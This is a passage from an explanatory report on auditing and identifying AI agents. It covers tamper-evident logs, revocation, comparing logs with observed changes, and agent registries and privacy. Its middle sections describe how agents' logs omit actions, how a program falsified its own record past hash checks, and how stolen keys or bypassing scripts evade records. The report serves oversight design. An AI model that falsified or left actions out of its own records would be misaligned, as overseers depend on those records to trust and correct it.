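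The replay by time of occurrence shows that the company had already revoked Translator. The replay by logging time shows why the broker still delivered Translator's message 40 seconds after the revocation. If each entry had only a logging time, the security team would appear to have acted after the payment. Payments had the director's authority in both replays, so the investigator can next check the contents of the messages. If the amount is €4,800 in the original invoice and €48,000 in the translation, Translator introduced the error.

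A replay of the record has to apply the end times of earlier delegations, because a delegation can expire without anyone writing an entry. Clocks on different computers may also disagree by a few seconds, so timestamps alone may put entries in the wrong order. References between entries help establish the right order, because a reply cannot come before the request that caused it.

### The AIMS minimum and a fuller record

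AIMS, the framework that Kasselman and colleagues describe, requires durable, tamper-evident logs of authorization decisions and of later steps such as revocations. Each event must include at least:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system that delegated to it, if there is one
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the decision
- the time and an identifier that connects related entries
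- any evidence about the agent's condition or risk that affected the decision
- any revocation or other remedy, with its cause

AIMS also recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task across services. When several organisations take part, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the organisations' records coherent. For invoice 327, the director's company runs that software, and it would need Translator's company to pass on the shared job number.

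*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the minimum includes the requested action but not its details, such as the recipient. An entry could therefore meet the requirement by recording that Payments asked to make a payment and the gateway allowed it, without the amount or the account. The list also omits what the agent had read beforehand.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but Zhao and colleagues note that it does not specify which records would settle a particular question. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

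*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a much fuller record for agents that work through many steps. The software writes an entry whenever information moves into, out of or within an agent's working state, such as when the agent reads a document, shortens its conversation history, saves a memory, takes an action or delegates to another agent. Each entry contains identifiers and hashes of the inputs and outputs, so an investigator can trace a false payment amount back to its source.

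They tested the software on 240 scripted runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault, such as a hidden instruction or the reuse of an old approval. The table shows how often each kind of record made it possible to find the exact step that caused the fault.

| Record | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| Standard tracing of the agent's activity | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
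| Full record without the inputs and outputs of each step | 48.3% |
| Full record | 98.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia placed the faults at the points their software records, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary failures. The drop to 48.3 per cent is still good evidence for recording what each agent received. An entry averaged only 524 bytes, so a job with a thousand entries needs about half a megabyte, plus storage for the full texts.

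### Hash chains

Most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). An attacker who hijacked Payments could delete entry 904 from such a file. NIST has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports. One way to do this is to have agents send entries to a separate service that can only add to the log. An administrator of that service might still change the files, but a tamper-evident log lets others detect the change.

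The simplest design is a hash chain. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash:

h₉₀₄ = H(entry 904, h₉₀₃)

If somebody changes the amount in entry 904 to €4,800, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 905. The forger can hide this by recomputing the hashes of entry 904 and every later entry. An auditor can then detect the change only with a copy of a later hash that the forger could not replace. The auditor also needs such a copy to detect deletions at the end of the log, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

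A secret key makes recomputation harder. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, used HMAC, the keyed function used in macaroons, to chain a log of people's decisions about halted agents. In tests of five kinds of tampering, including deleting, reordering and altering entries, the software detected all 100 attempts of each kind. The simulated forger did not have the key, but the company that runs such a log normally does, so the chain protects against outsiders but not against the company.

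### Merkle trees

To check one old entry against a recent hash, an auditor has to work through every entry in between. A Merkle tree shortens this by combining hashes in pairs. For entries 901 to 904, the software computes:

1. a hash of each entry: a, b, c and d
2. a hash of each pair: ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d)
3. the root: H(ab, cd)

Suppose the auditor already has the root and wants proof that entry 904 is in the log. The company supplies the entry and the hashes c and ab. The auditor hashes the entry to get d, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result equals the root, the log contained exactly this entry when the company computed the root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries.

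The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A million entries require about 20 levels, because log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9. With 32-byte hashes, the proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

The auditor can also check that the company has only added entries to the log. When the company adds entry 905, with the hash e, the new root is H(old root, e). An auditor with the old root asks for e and checks that H(old root, e) equals the new root. If the company had altered entry 904 in the meantime, it could not find a value of e that worked. For most log sizes this proof needs several hashes, about as many as the proof for a single entry.

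Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the two methods. Their recorder puts events in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and then chains the root of each batch, M, to the previous result:

R_t = H(M_t, R_{t−1})

If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next batch no longer matches the one before it. Proving that an event belongs to a batch of 100 requires seven hashes from that batch's tree. The recorder added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

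### Outside witnesses

The director's company computes its own roots, so it could hide the payment by rewriting entry 904, rebuilding the tree and giving the investigator a new root. Every proof would still pass. It could also show the investigator one version of the log and Translator's company another.

A witness is an outside party that receives each root and keeps it. Before accepting a new root, the witness checks the proof that the log has only grown since the previous root. The investigator takes the root from the witness instead of the company. The company can no longer rewrite an entry that an accepted root covers, and two auditors who use the same witness will see the same history. The root is only 32 bytes and does not reveal the entries.

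If the company sends a root every hour, no root covers the 14:03 payment until 15:00, so a dishonest administrator has 57 minutes to rewrite the entry. Sending roots more often shortens this period but does not eliminate it.

The witness can be a timestamping authority, which signs each root with the time it arrived, or a transparency log that others can inspect. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead published their roots on a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 for 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not already agreed on a neutral party. When they have, a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. The director's company and Translator's company could name a witness in their existing contract.

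A witness can also be dishonest or hacked. For companies that need protection against this, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several transparency logs and comparing them. Even honest witnesses cannot restore lost entries, because a root does not contain them. The company or somebody else still has to keep the entries.

### Signatures before and after a revocation

Suppose a thief copies Reader's key and the company revokes it at 11:00 on 20 March. If this invalidated everything Reader had signed, the investigator would lose the evidence of Reader's delegation to Translator the day before. Fernandez's design therefore keeps a signature valid if its signer had not yet been revoked at the recorded time, and flags the later revocation. It rejects any signature whose recorded time is after the revocation.

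A valid signature still proves who signed a delegation after the permission has ended. A delegation that Reader signed at 10:50 is still genuine evidence after 11:00, although Translator can no longer use it.

This rule depends on the time in the record, which a thief may falsify. Fernandez's software also refuses a new record if its time differs from the verifier's clock by more than 300 seconds. In tests, it accepted records that were 299 seconds off and rejected those that were 301 seconds off. The same two rules applied to Reader's key would give these results:

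| Who signs, and when | Time in the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reader at 10:50 | 10:50:00 | Valid, and flagged after the revocation |
| Thief at 11:04 | 11:04:00 | Rejected, because the key was revoked |
| Thief at 11:04 | 10:59:30 | Accepted, because the time is before the revocation and only 270 seconds old |

The last row is possible because the system that creates a record also sets its time, and nothing outside that system confirms it. Fernandez leaves stolen keys outside the scope of the design. A timestamping authority would close this gap, since it would sign the thief's record with the time 11:04. A witnessed log can do the same. If the witness received a root at 10:55 that covers Reader's delegation, the delegation existed by then, and the thief cannot add a false one under that root.

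Even with trusted time, the thief may have used the key before anyone noticed the theft. If the theft happened at 10:40, signatures from the next 20 minutes have correct times but may not be Reader's. The revocation entry should therefore also give the earliest time the key might have been stolen, so that investigators can treat later signatures as doubtful.

### Actions missing from the log

If a forgotten script uses an old bank password to pay a supplier €9,000 without going through the payment gateway, the log will have no entry for the payment, but its hashes, signatures and growth proofs will all be correct. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude this problem from their goals. Their recorder protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives every event.

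Zhao and colleagues prove that stronger signatures cannot reveal a payment that an agent leaves out of its log. If the Payments agent logs three approved payments, the log looks the same whether those were its only payments or it also made a fourth without approval and left it out. No method can therefore establish from that log alone that every payment had approval. The auditor needs a record that the fourth payment would have changed, such as the bank's.

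Disproving the claim is easier, because one payment without an approval is enough if the list of approvals is complete. If the company has lost the approvals for that hour, the payment may have been approved even though no record of it remains, and Zhao and colleagues would call the claim "undecidable".

Agents' records have gaps even without an attacker. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the software that runs the agent writes the record. In 19 of 28 runs, the record from SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left out tool calls that the model had proposed. In some of these runs, the model proposed several calls at once, and the software refused them all without recording the proposal or the refusal.

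The researchers also made one program falsify its own record as it ran, and all 28 false records passed the hash chain check. Closer reading did not help much either. When the researchers altered real records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. A human panel, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the originals.

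The researchers got much better results by logging the traffic between the agent's software and the model from outside and comparing that log with the software's own record. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

Another approach, used in *Bounded Agents*, is to make the enforcement point store its evidence before it lets an action run, so every action that passes through it has a record. The forgotten script would still go unrecorded because it never reaches the enforcement point. If the system crashes after storing the evidence but before running the action, the log will contain an action that never took place, so the company should record the result separately.

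### Comparing the log with observed changes

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a check that catches both missing and false entries. The paper is about skills, packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents, but the check works for any action that leaves a visible change. Let D be the changes that somebody observes by comparing the state before and after a run, and let S be the actions that the log lists as approved and successfully carried out. The log passes if

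D = S

when both are reduced to an operation and its target, such as "pay invoice 327". Repetitions count, so two payments need two entries. Suppose the company compares its log with the bank statement:

| Operation and target | In the log | On the statement | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 327 | 1 | 1 | The records match |
| Pay invoice 328 | 1 | 2 | One payment bypassed the gateway |
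| Pay invoice 329 | 1 | 0 | The entry is false, or the payment failed unnoticed |

A payment for the wrong invoice would appear as one extra item and one missing item. Metere tested the check in 27,000 simulated runs. A fifth of the runs had no fault, and each of the rest had one of four kinds: an action that bypassed the gate, a forged entry, a silent failure or a wrong target. The check detected every fault and raised no false alarms. It catches these four kinds of fault by definition, so the result mostly confirms that the software carries out the comparison correctly.

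Invoice 327 passes even though the company overpaid by €43,200, because the check ignores amounts. Comparing amounts would catch a payment logged as €4,800 but carried out as €48,000. It would not catch this error, because both records contain the same wrong figure. Metere names two other limitations. An agent may read and leak confidential invoices without changing anything the check can observe. If somebody else changes the same files during the run, the check may attribute that change to the agent.

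Comparing the two records is most reliable when different parties write them. An attacker who controls the software that produces both the log and the list of observed changes can make them agree. A statement from the bank avoids this problem, and Translator's company could likewise supply its own record of the requests it received from Reader. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all conspire to hide it.

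## Who controls agent registries and what they reveal

Suppose the director's bank accepts payment orders only from agents that a certain registry lists as active. Whoever runs that registry could then stop the Payments agent, and with it the company's payments to suppliers, by changing one field in an entry. The operator would not have to show that Payments did anything wrong.

A registry's power depends on how many services check it. If only one bank does, a company whose agent has no entry can move to another bank. If every bank does, that agent cannot pay anyone, so registration can become compulsory in practice without a law. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system in which registration is voluntary, but notes that the pressure to register grows with the number of services that demand proof of it.

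### Four kinds of operator

| Who controls entry | Who can be wrongly excluded | Who can appeal | If an attacker takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Competitors, and customers in a dispute | Customers, under their contract | Every entry is at risk |
| A government | Foreigners, people without the right documents, critics of the government | Anyone with access to an independent court | Every entry is at risk, and perhaps the names of all owners |
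| A federation of registrars | Agents whose registrar the other members expel | Owners, who can also move to another registrar | One registrar's false entries may pass everywhere |
| An open ledger | People who cannot pay the fee | Nobody, because no operator can correct an entry | A thief with an entry's key controls that entry |

A company's directory of its own agents does little harm to outsiders. But if a company sells agents and also runs a registry that others depend on, it gains by refusing to register a rival's translation agent, for example. The rival may have no contract under which to complain.

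A government must often give people reasons for its decisions and a hearing, but this helps only where courts are independent. Registration requirements can also exclude people by accident. In the Chinese system, individuals register with a face scan, so anyone the scan fails to recognise cannot register. Such failures affect some groups more than others, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

A federation lets owners choose their registrar but also gives attackers more targets. If each of 20 registrars independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Other members can limit the damage by rejecting entries from the affected registrar, but this also cuts off its honest customers.

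Anyone can add an entry to an open ledger, so somebody still has to decide which agents to trust. Services will probably rely on a list of reputable agents, and whoever keeps that list can exclude an agent much as a registry operator could.

Appeals are difficult under all four arrangements because no agreed standard exists. An executive at Saviynt, which sells identity software, says in Computer Weekly's *How IAM providers are preparing for agentic AI* that no certification authority can vouch that an agent is not a bad actor. An operator that refuses "unsafe" agents has to use its own judgement.

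The operator also cannot wait for a hearing before every revocation, because a hijacked agent could do serious damage during even an hour's notice. A more practical rule would let the operator suspend an agent at once but require the operator to give a reason and review the decision by a fixed deadline.

### What governments and standards bodies have done

Most official work so far is guidance and preparation. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked companies how they might identify agents and which existing standards would need to change. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may include them. It therefore covers Payments and Reader but not a stranger's agent that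 contacts the company over the open web.

The draft drew more than 600 responses. Ten design tenets followed on 27 October in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a post on NIST's blog with three co-authors. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them:

- Each agent has its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it.
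- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people take part when the stakes are high.
- The rules on what an agent may do are separate from the model's decisions about what to try.
- The agent cannot alter the record of its actions.

NIST acknowledges that existing technology does not fully meet all ten. It plans to test products in its laboratory and publish a voluntary practice guide.

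The World Bank has looked at how much national identity systems can already establish. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports the ratings that Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the bank, gave in a webinar on 11 November. Applied to the finance director's company, they look like this:

| Question | Rating of existing systems |
|---|---|
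| Is the person who approved this the finance director? | Strong |
| On whose behalf is Payments acting? | Partial |
| May the director act for the company? | Weak |
| Does Payments have authority for this €48,000 payment? | "To be built" |

The ratings are general judgements and do not compare countries. They suggest that the bank would need a reliable record of who may act for each company, in addition to a national register of agents. Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations service already lets websites check in real time whether a person may act for another person or for an organisation.

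The World Bank is working with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. On 9 July 2026, the ITU launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, with the backing of 54 governments. The group cannot issue binding standards, but it passes its reports to bodies that write standards. It scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November in Paris. Its co-chair, Debora Comparin, wants to avoid repeating the history of digital identity for people, which still works poorly across borders.

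China has gone further, through several documents with different legal force:

- In June 2026, it released seven national standards on connecting agents. Li (2026), in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*, reports that they cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and use outside tools. The press calls the identifiers "digital ID cards", as in Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). The standards' number, GB/Z 185-2026, marks them as guidance, and 新浪网's *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a report on the news site Sina, also describes them that way.
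- On 24 August, the country's payments association published a code that begins with a "know your agent" system. Payment companies are to establish whose agent they are dealing with, how much authority it has and how to stop it. The code is voluntary in name, but OhmyNews' *KYA가 그리는 중국 에이전트 사회의 신호등*, a South Korean commentary, argues that it became the working standard because WeChat Pay and Alipay take part.
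- On 13 November, 11 ministries and other state bodies issued rules on digital identities that use a national blockchain. Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027* reports that the rules take effect on 1 March 2027 and encourage the use of these identities for verifying AI agents.
- The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers. It does not yet prescribe how agents will prove their identity or their authority, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

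Before China released its standards, Estonia announced a plan to assign digital identities to AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. The announcement does not oblige anyone to register an agent.

### What an identifier gives away

If a woman's agent uses the same identifier to book a clinic appointment, ask a bank about a loan and order groceries, the three companies can combine their records without knowing her name. If the agent has the groceries delivered to her home, the address reveals who she is. He et al. concede that no identity system can prevent this kind of disclosure, because what an agent does can identify its owner.

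A chain of delegations can also reveal a company's secrets. Suppose the director's company is short of money and authorises a debt adviser's agent to renegotiate its bills. The agent has to show suppliers a chain of delegations leading back to the company, perhaps through an agent named `restructuring`. A supplier who sees that name may demand payment in advance.

The registry can also reveal which companies do business with each other, because its operator can record each time Translator's company checks whether Reader is still active. Translator's company could avoid these lookups by downloading the status of all agents at once, but it would then learn of revocations later. A public log of registrations shows anyone what kinds of agents a company is setting up, if the agents' names describe their jobs.

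### Hiding the connections

One remedy is to give an agent a different identifier at each service. A registry with a secret key k can compute them with HMAC, the keyed function that macaroons use:

identifier at service s = HMAC(k, agent's permanent identifier and s)

The bank always receives the same identifier for Payments, so it can keep a history, but it cannot match it with the one the invoice store receives. The registry has to calculate the identifiers, because an agent that chose its own key could get a new identifier after every ban.

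Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose separate identifiers of this kind after a workshop with 25 specialists. An outside registry would record the person or company responsible for each one, much as a vehicle office records who owns a number plate. A service could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for more information, such as the limits on the agent's authority. The main drawback comes after an attack. If the invoice store catches a malicious agent, it cannot warn the bank by passing on the identifier, so both need the registry's help.

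Selective disclosure lets an agent show only part of a credential. The issuer combines each claim with its own random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. To prove that an auditor has approved its security, the agent reveals that claim and its random number. The service checking the credential recomputes the hash and finds it in the signed list, while the other claims stay hidden.

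But the signature can identify the agent. According to He and colleagues, the planned European identity wallet relies on formats in which the issuer's signature is the same each time somebody uses a credential. EU law forbids issuers to track people this way without permission, but the technology does not prevent it. An issuer could instead supply a new credential for every use, but an agent that makes 10,000 calls a day would then need 10,000 new credentials daily.

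With a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, an agent doesn't have to show its credential at all. Payments could prove that it has a valid credential with a payment limit of at least €48,000, without revealing the actual limit or the signature. Concordium's *Identity Without Surveillance by Design*, a blockchain company's account of its own product, describes credentials that let an agent prove what it may do without revealing who authorised it.

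These proofs take more computing power than an ordinary signature check and require new software at every service. Perfect anonymity also makes Sybil attacks easier, because a service cannot tell whether a thousand proofs come from one agent or a thousand. To prevent this, the proof can include an identifier for the agent that stays the same each time it uses a particular service, but that service can then build a history of the agent.

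### Splitting the owner's name between two agencies

He and colleagues describe a different remedy, in which two Chinese agencies each hold half of the link between an agent and its owner. Shah and Kathrotia cite the system as an example of tying agents to somebody legally responsible. Suppose a freelance translator wants to register an agent:

1. The freelancer proves their identity once to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends the State Information Center a reference number but no name.
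2. The freelancer links the agent to this verified identity. The State Information Center registers the agent's public key and issues a credential for it.
3. The agent uses the credential to create a new proof for each call to a service that requires one. The service can see that a verified person is behind the agent but not who it is, and it keeps the proof.
4. If the agent commits fraud, a legal authority can order the State Information Center to hand over the reference number. It then orders the ministry to match the number to a name.

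| | Owner's name | Reference number | Agent's identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Yes | Yes | No |
| State Information Center | No | Yes | Yes |
| Services that the agent calls | No | No | Yes |
| Legal authority after both orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who breaches only one agency cannot match agents to names. Companies use a separate business register because their identities are mostly public.

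The protection against the state is much weaker, because both agencies belong to it and only policy and law stop them from answering an improper request. The system does not notify the owner after a trace. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to check for abuse. The State Information Center can also see which agents belong to the same unnamed person.

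It can block all of a person's agents without knowing the person's name. Procedure allows this only after an authorised government agency formally requests it. He et al. say that nobody has settled which agencies qualify or how a blocked owner can appeal.

The split also has drawbacks for other people. A fraud victim must go through the authorities to find out who owns the agent. Helpers that share a parent's key are indistinguishable from the parent. Each agent uses the same public identifier everywhere, so services can still combine their records about it.

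A cryptographic alternative would divide the ability to identify an owner among, say, five parties and require any three of them to cooperate. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better, because one or two parties could not identify anyone on their own. It would be harder to run, though, since an investigation would stall if three of the parties were unavailable, and it might not prevent abuse if a government appointed all five.

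They suggest choosing between such designs by asking whether owners have more to fear from companies or from the state. Where courts do not effectively limit the state's power to trace people, they advise against holding the link at all. They leave open whether this applies to China. Their independence is limited because they include the system's developer and staff of the agencies that run it. They also predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, so agents registered in one group of countries may be of little use in the other.

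### Whether registration should be compulsory

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that before the law can hold anyone accountable for harm by an AI agent, it has to establish which AI did it. Hadfield and colleagues note that investigators traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, but that victims of an untraceable agent would have nobody to pursue. Monitoring agents, rating them and restricting their actions can all reduce harm, but He and colleagues argue that only tracing an agent to a responsible person gives a victim a legal remedy.

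Registration would also help during an incident. If an unknown agent floods a hospital with requests, the hospital can block it but needs the operator's help to shut it down. A register would show whom to call. If registration is voluntary, though, careless operators are probably the least likely to register.

Companies that sell identity products mostly favour identifying every agent. SpruceID, which makes digital credentials, told NIST that agents need identity governance comparable to that for human users. These companies would profit from a broad requirement, but their argument could still be right.

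The main objections concern the people a general rule would affect. An employee might want an agent to look for a lawyer or submit a complaint about their employer, and might not trust a promise that their name will stay hidden. Registration would also take small developers more time per agent than large ones. If it takes two hours, a student who tries out 30 agents in a term spends 60 hours registering them, while a large company can automate the process.

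Criminals will not register honestly, whatever the law requires. They can run a freely available model on their own computers, where no provider checks for a registry entry, or pay somebody else to register. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified owners, as has happened with other real-name systems. Their design makes buying an identity cheap because one face scan is enough for any number of agents. An investigator might trace 500 fraudulent agents to a person who sold a scan for €100.

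Compulsory registration can still work indirectly if services turn away unregistered agents. But an agent can log in as a person, and most organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey could not clearly tell the two apart. To prevent this, services would have to make everyone prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues list this burden among the drawbacks of agent IDs, so the case for a universal rule depends partly on how much inconvenience and loss of privacy people will accept even when they are not using an agent.

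A narrower rule would require identification only for certain actions. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to the rules for people, who need an ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They suggest stricter checks when an agent opens an account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological materials, and they think industry could start these checks without new legislation. Chan and colleagues' 2024 proposal also called for agent IDs only in some cases.

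This approach exempts most experiments and places the checks at businesses that can refuse a customer. It does little about harm that bypasses those businesses, such as a break-in with stolen passwords. Very strict limits could also push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which Hadfield and colleagues consider harder to supervise.

There is little evidence yet on how well any of these rules would work. He and colleagues described their system before its public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and promised to publish figures on misuse and tracing if the government allows it. They warn that a count of zero traces could mean either that registration deters fraud or that hardly anyone uses the system.

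For now, the narrower rule seems easier to justify. Payments moves money, so it would need an entry that the bank can check. Reader and Audit could stay in the company's private directory. Translator's company could identify itself in its contract with the director's company, without publicly listing its customers or its 3,000 daily workers.
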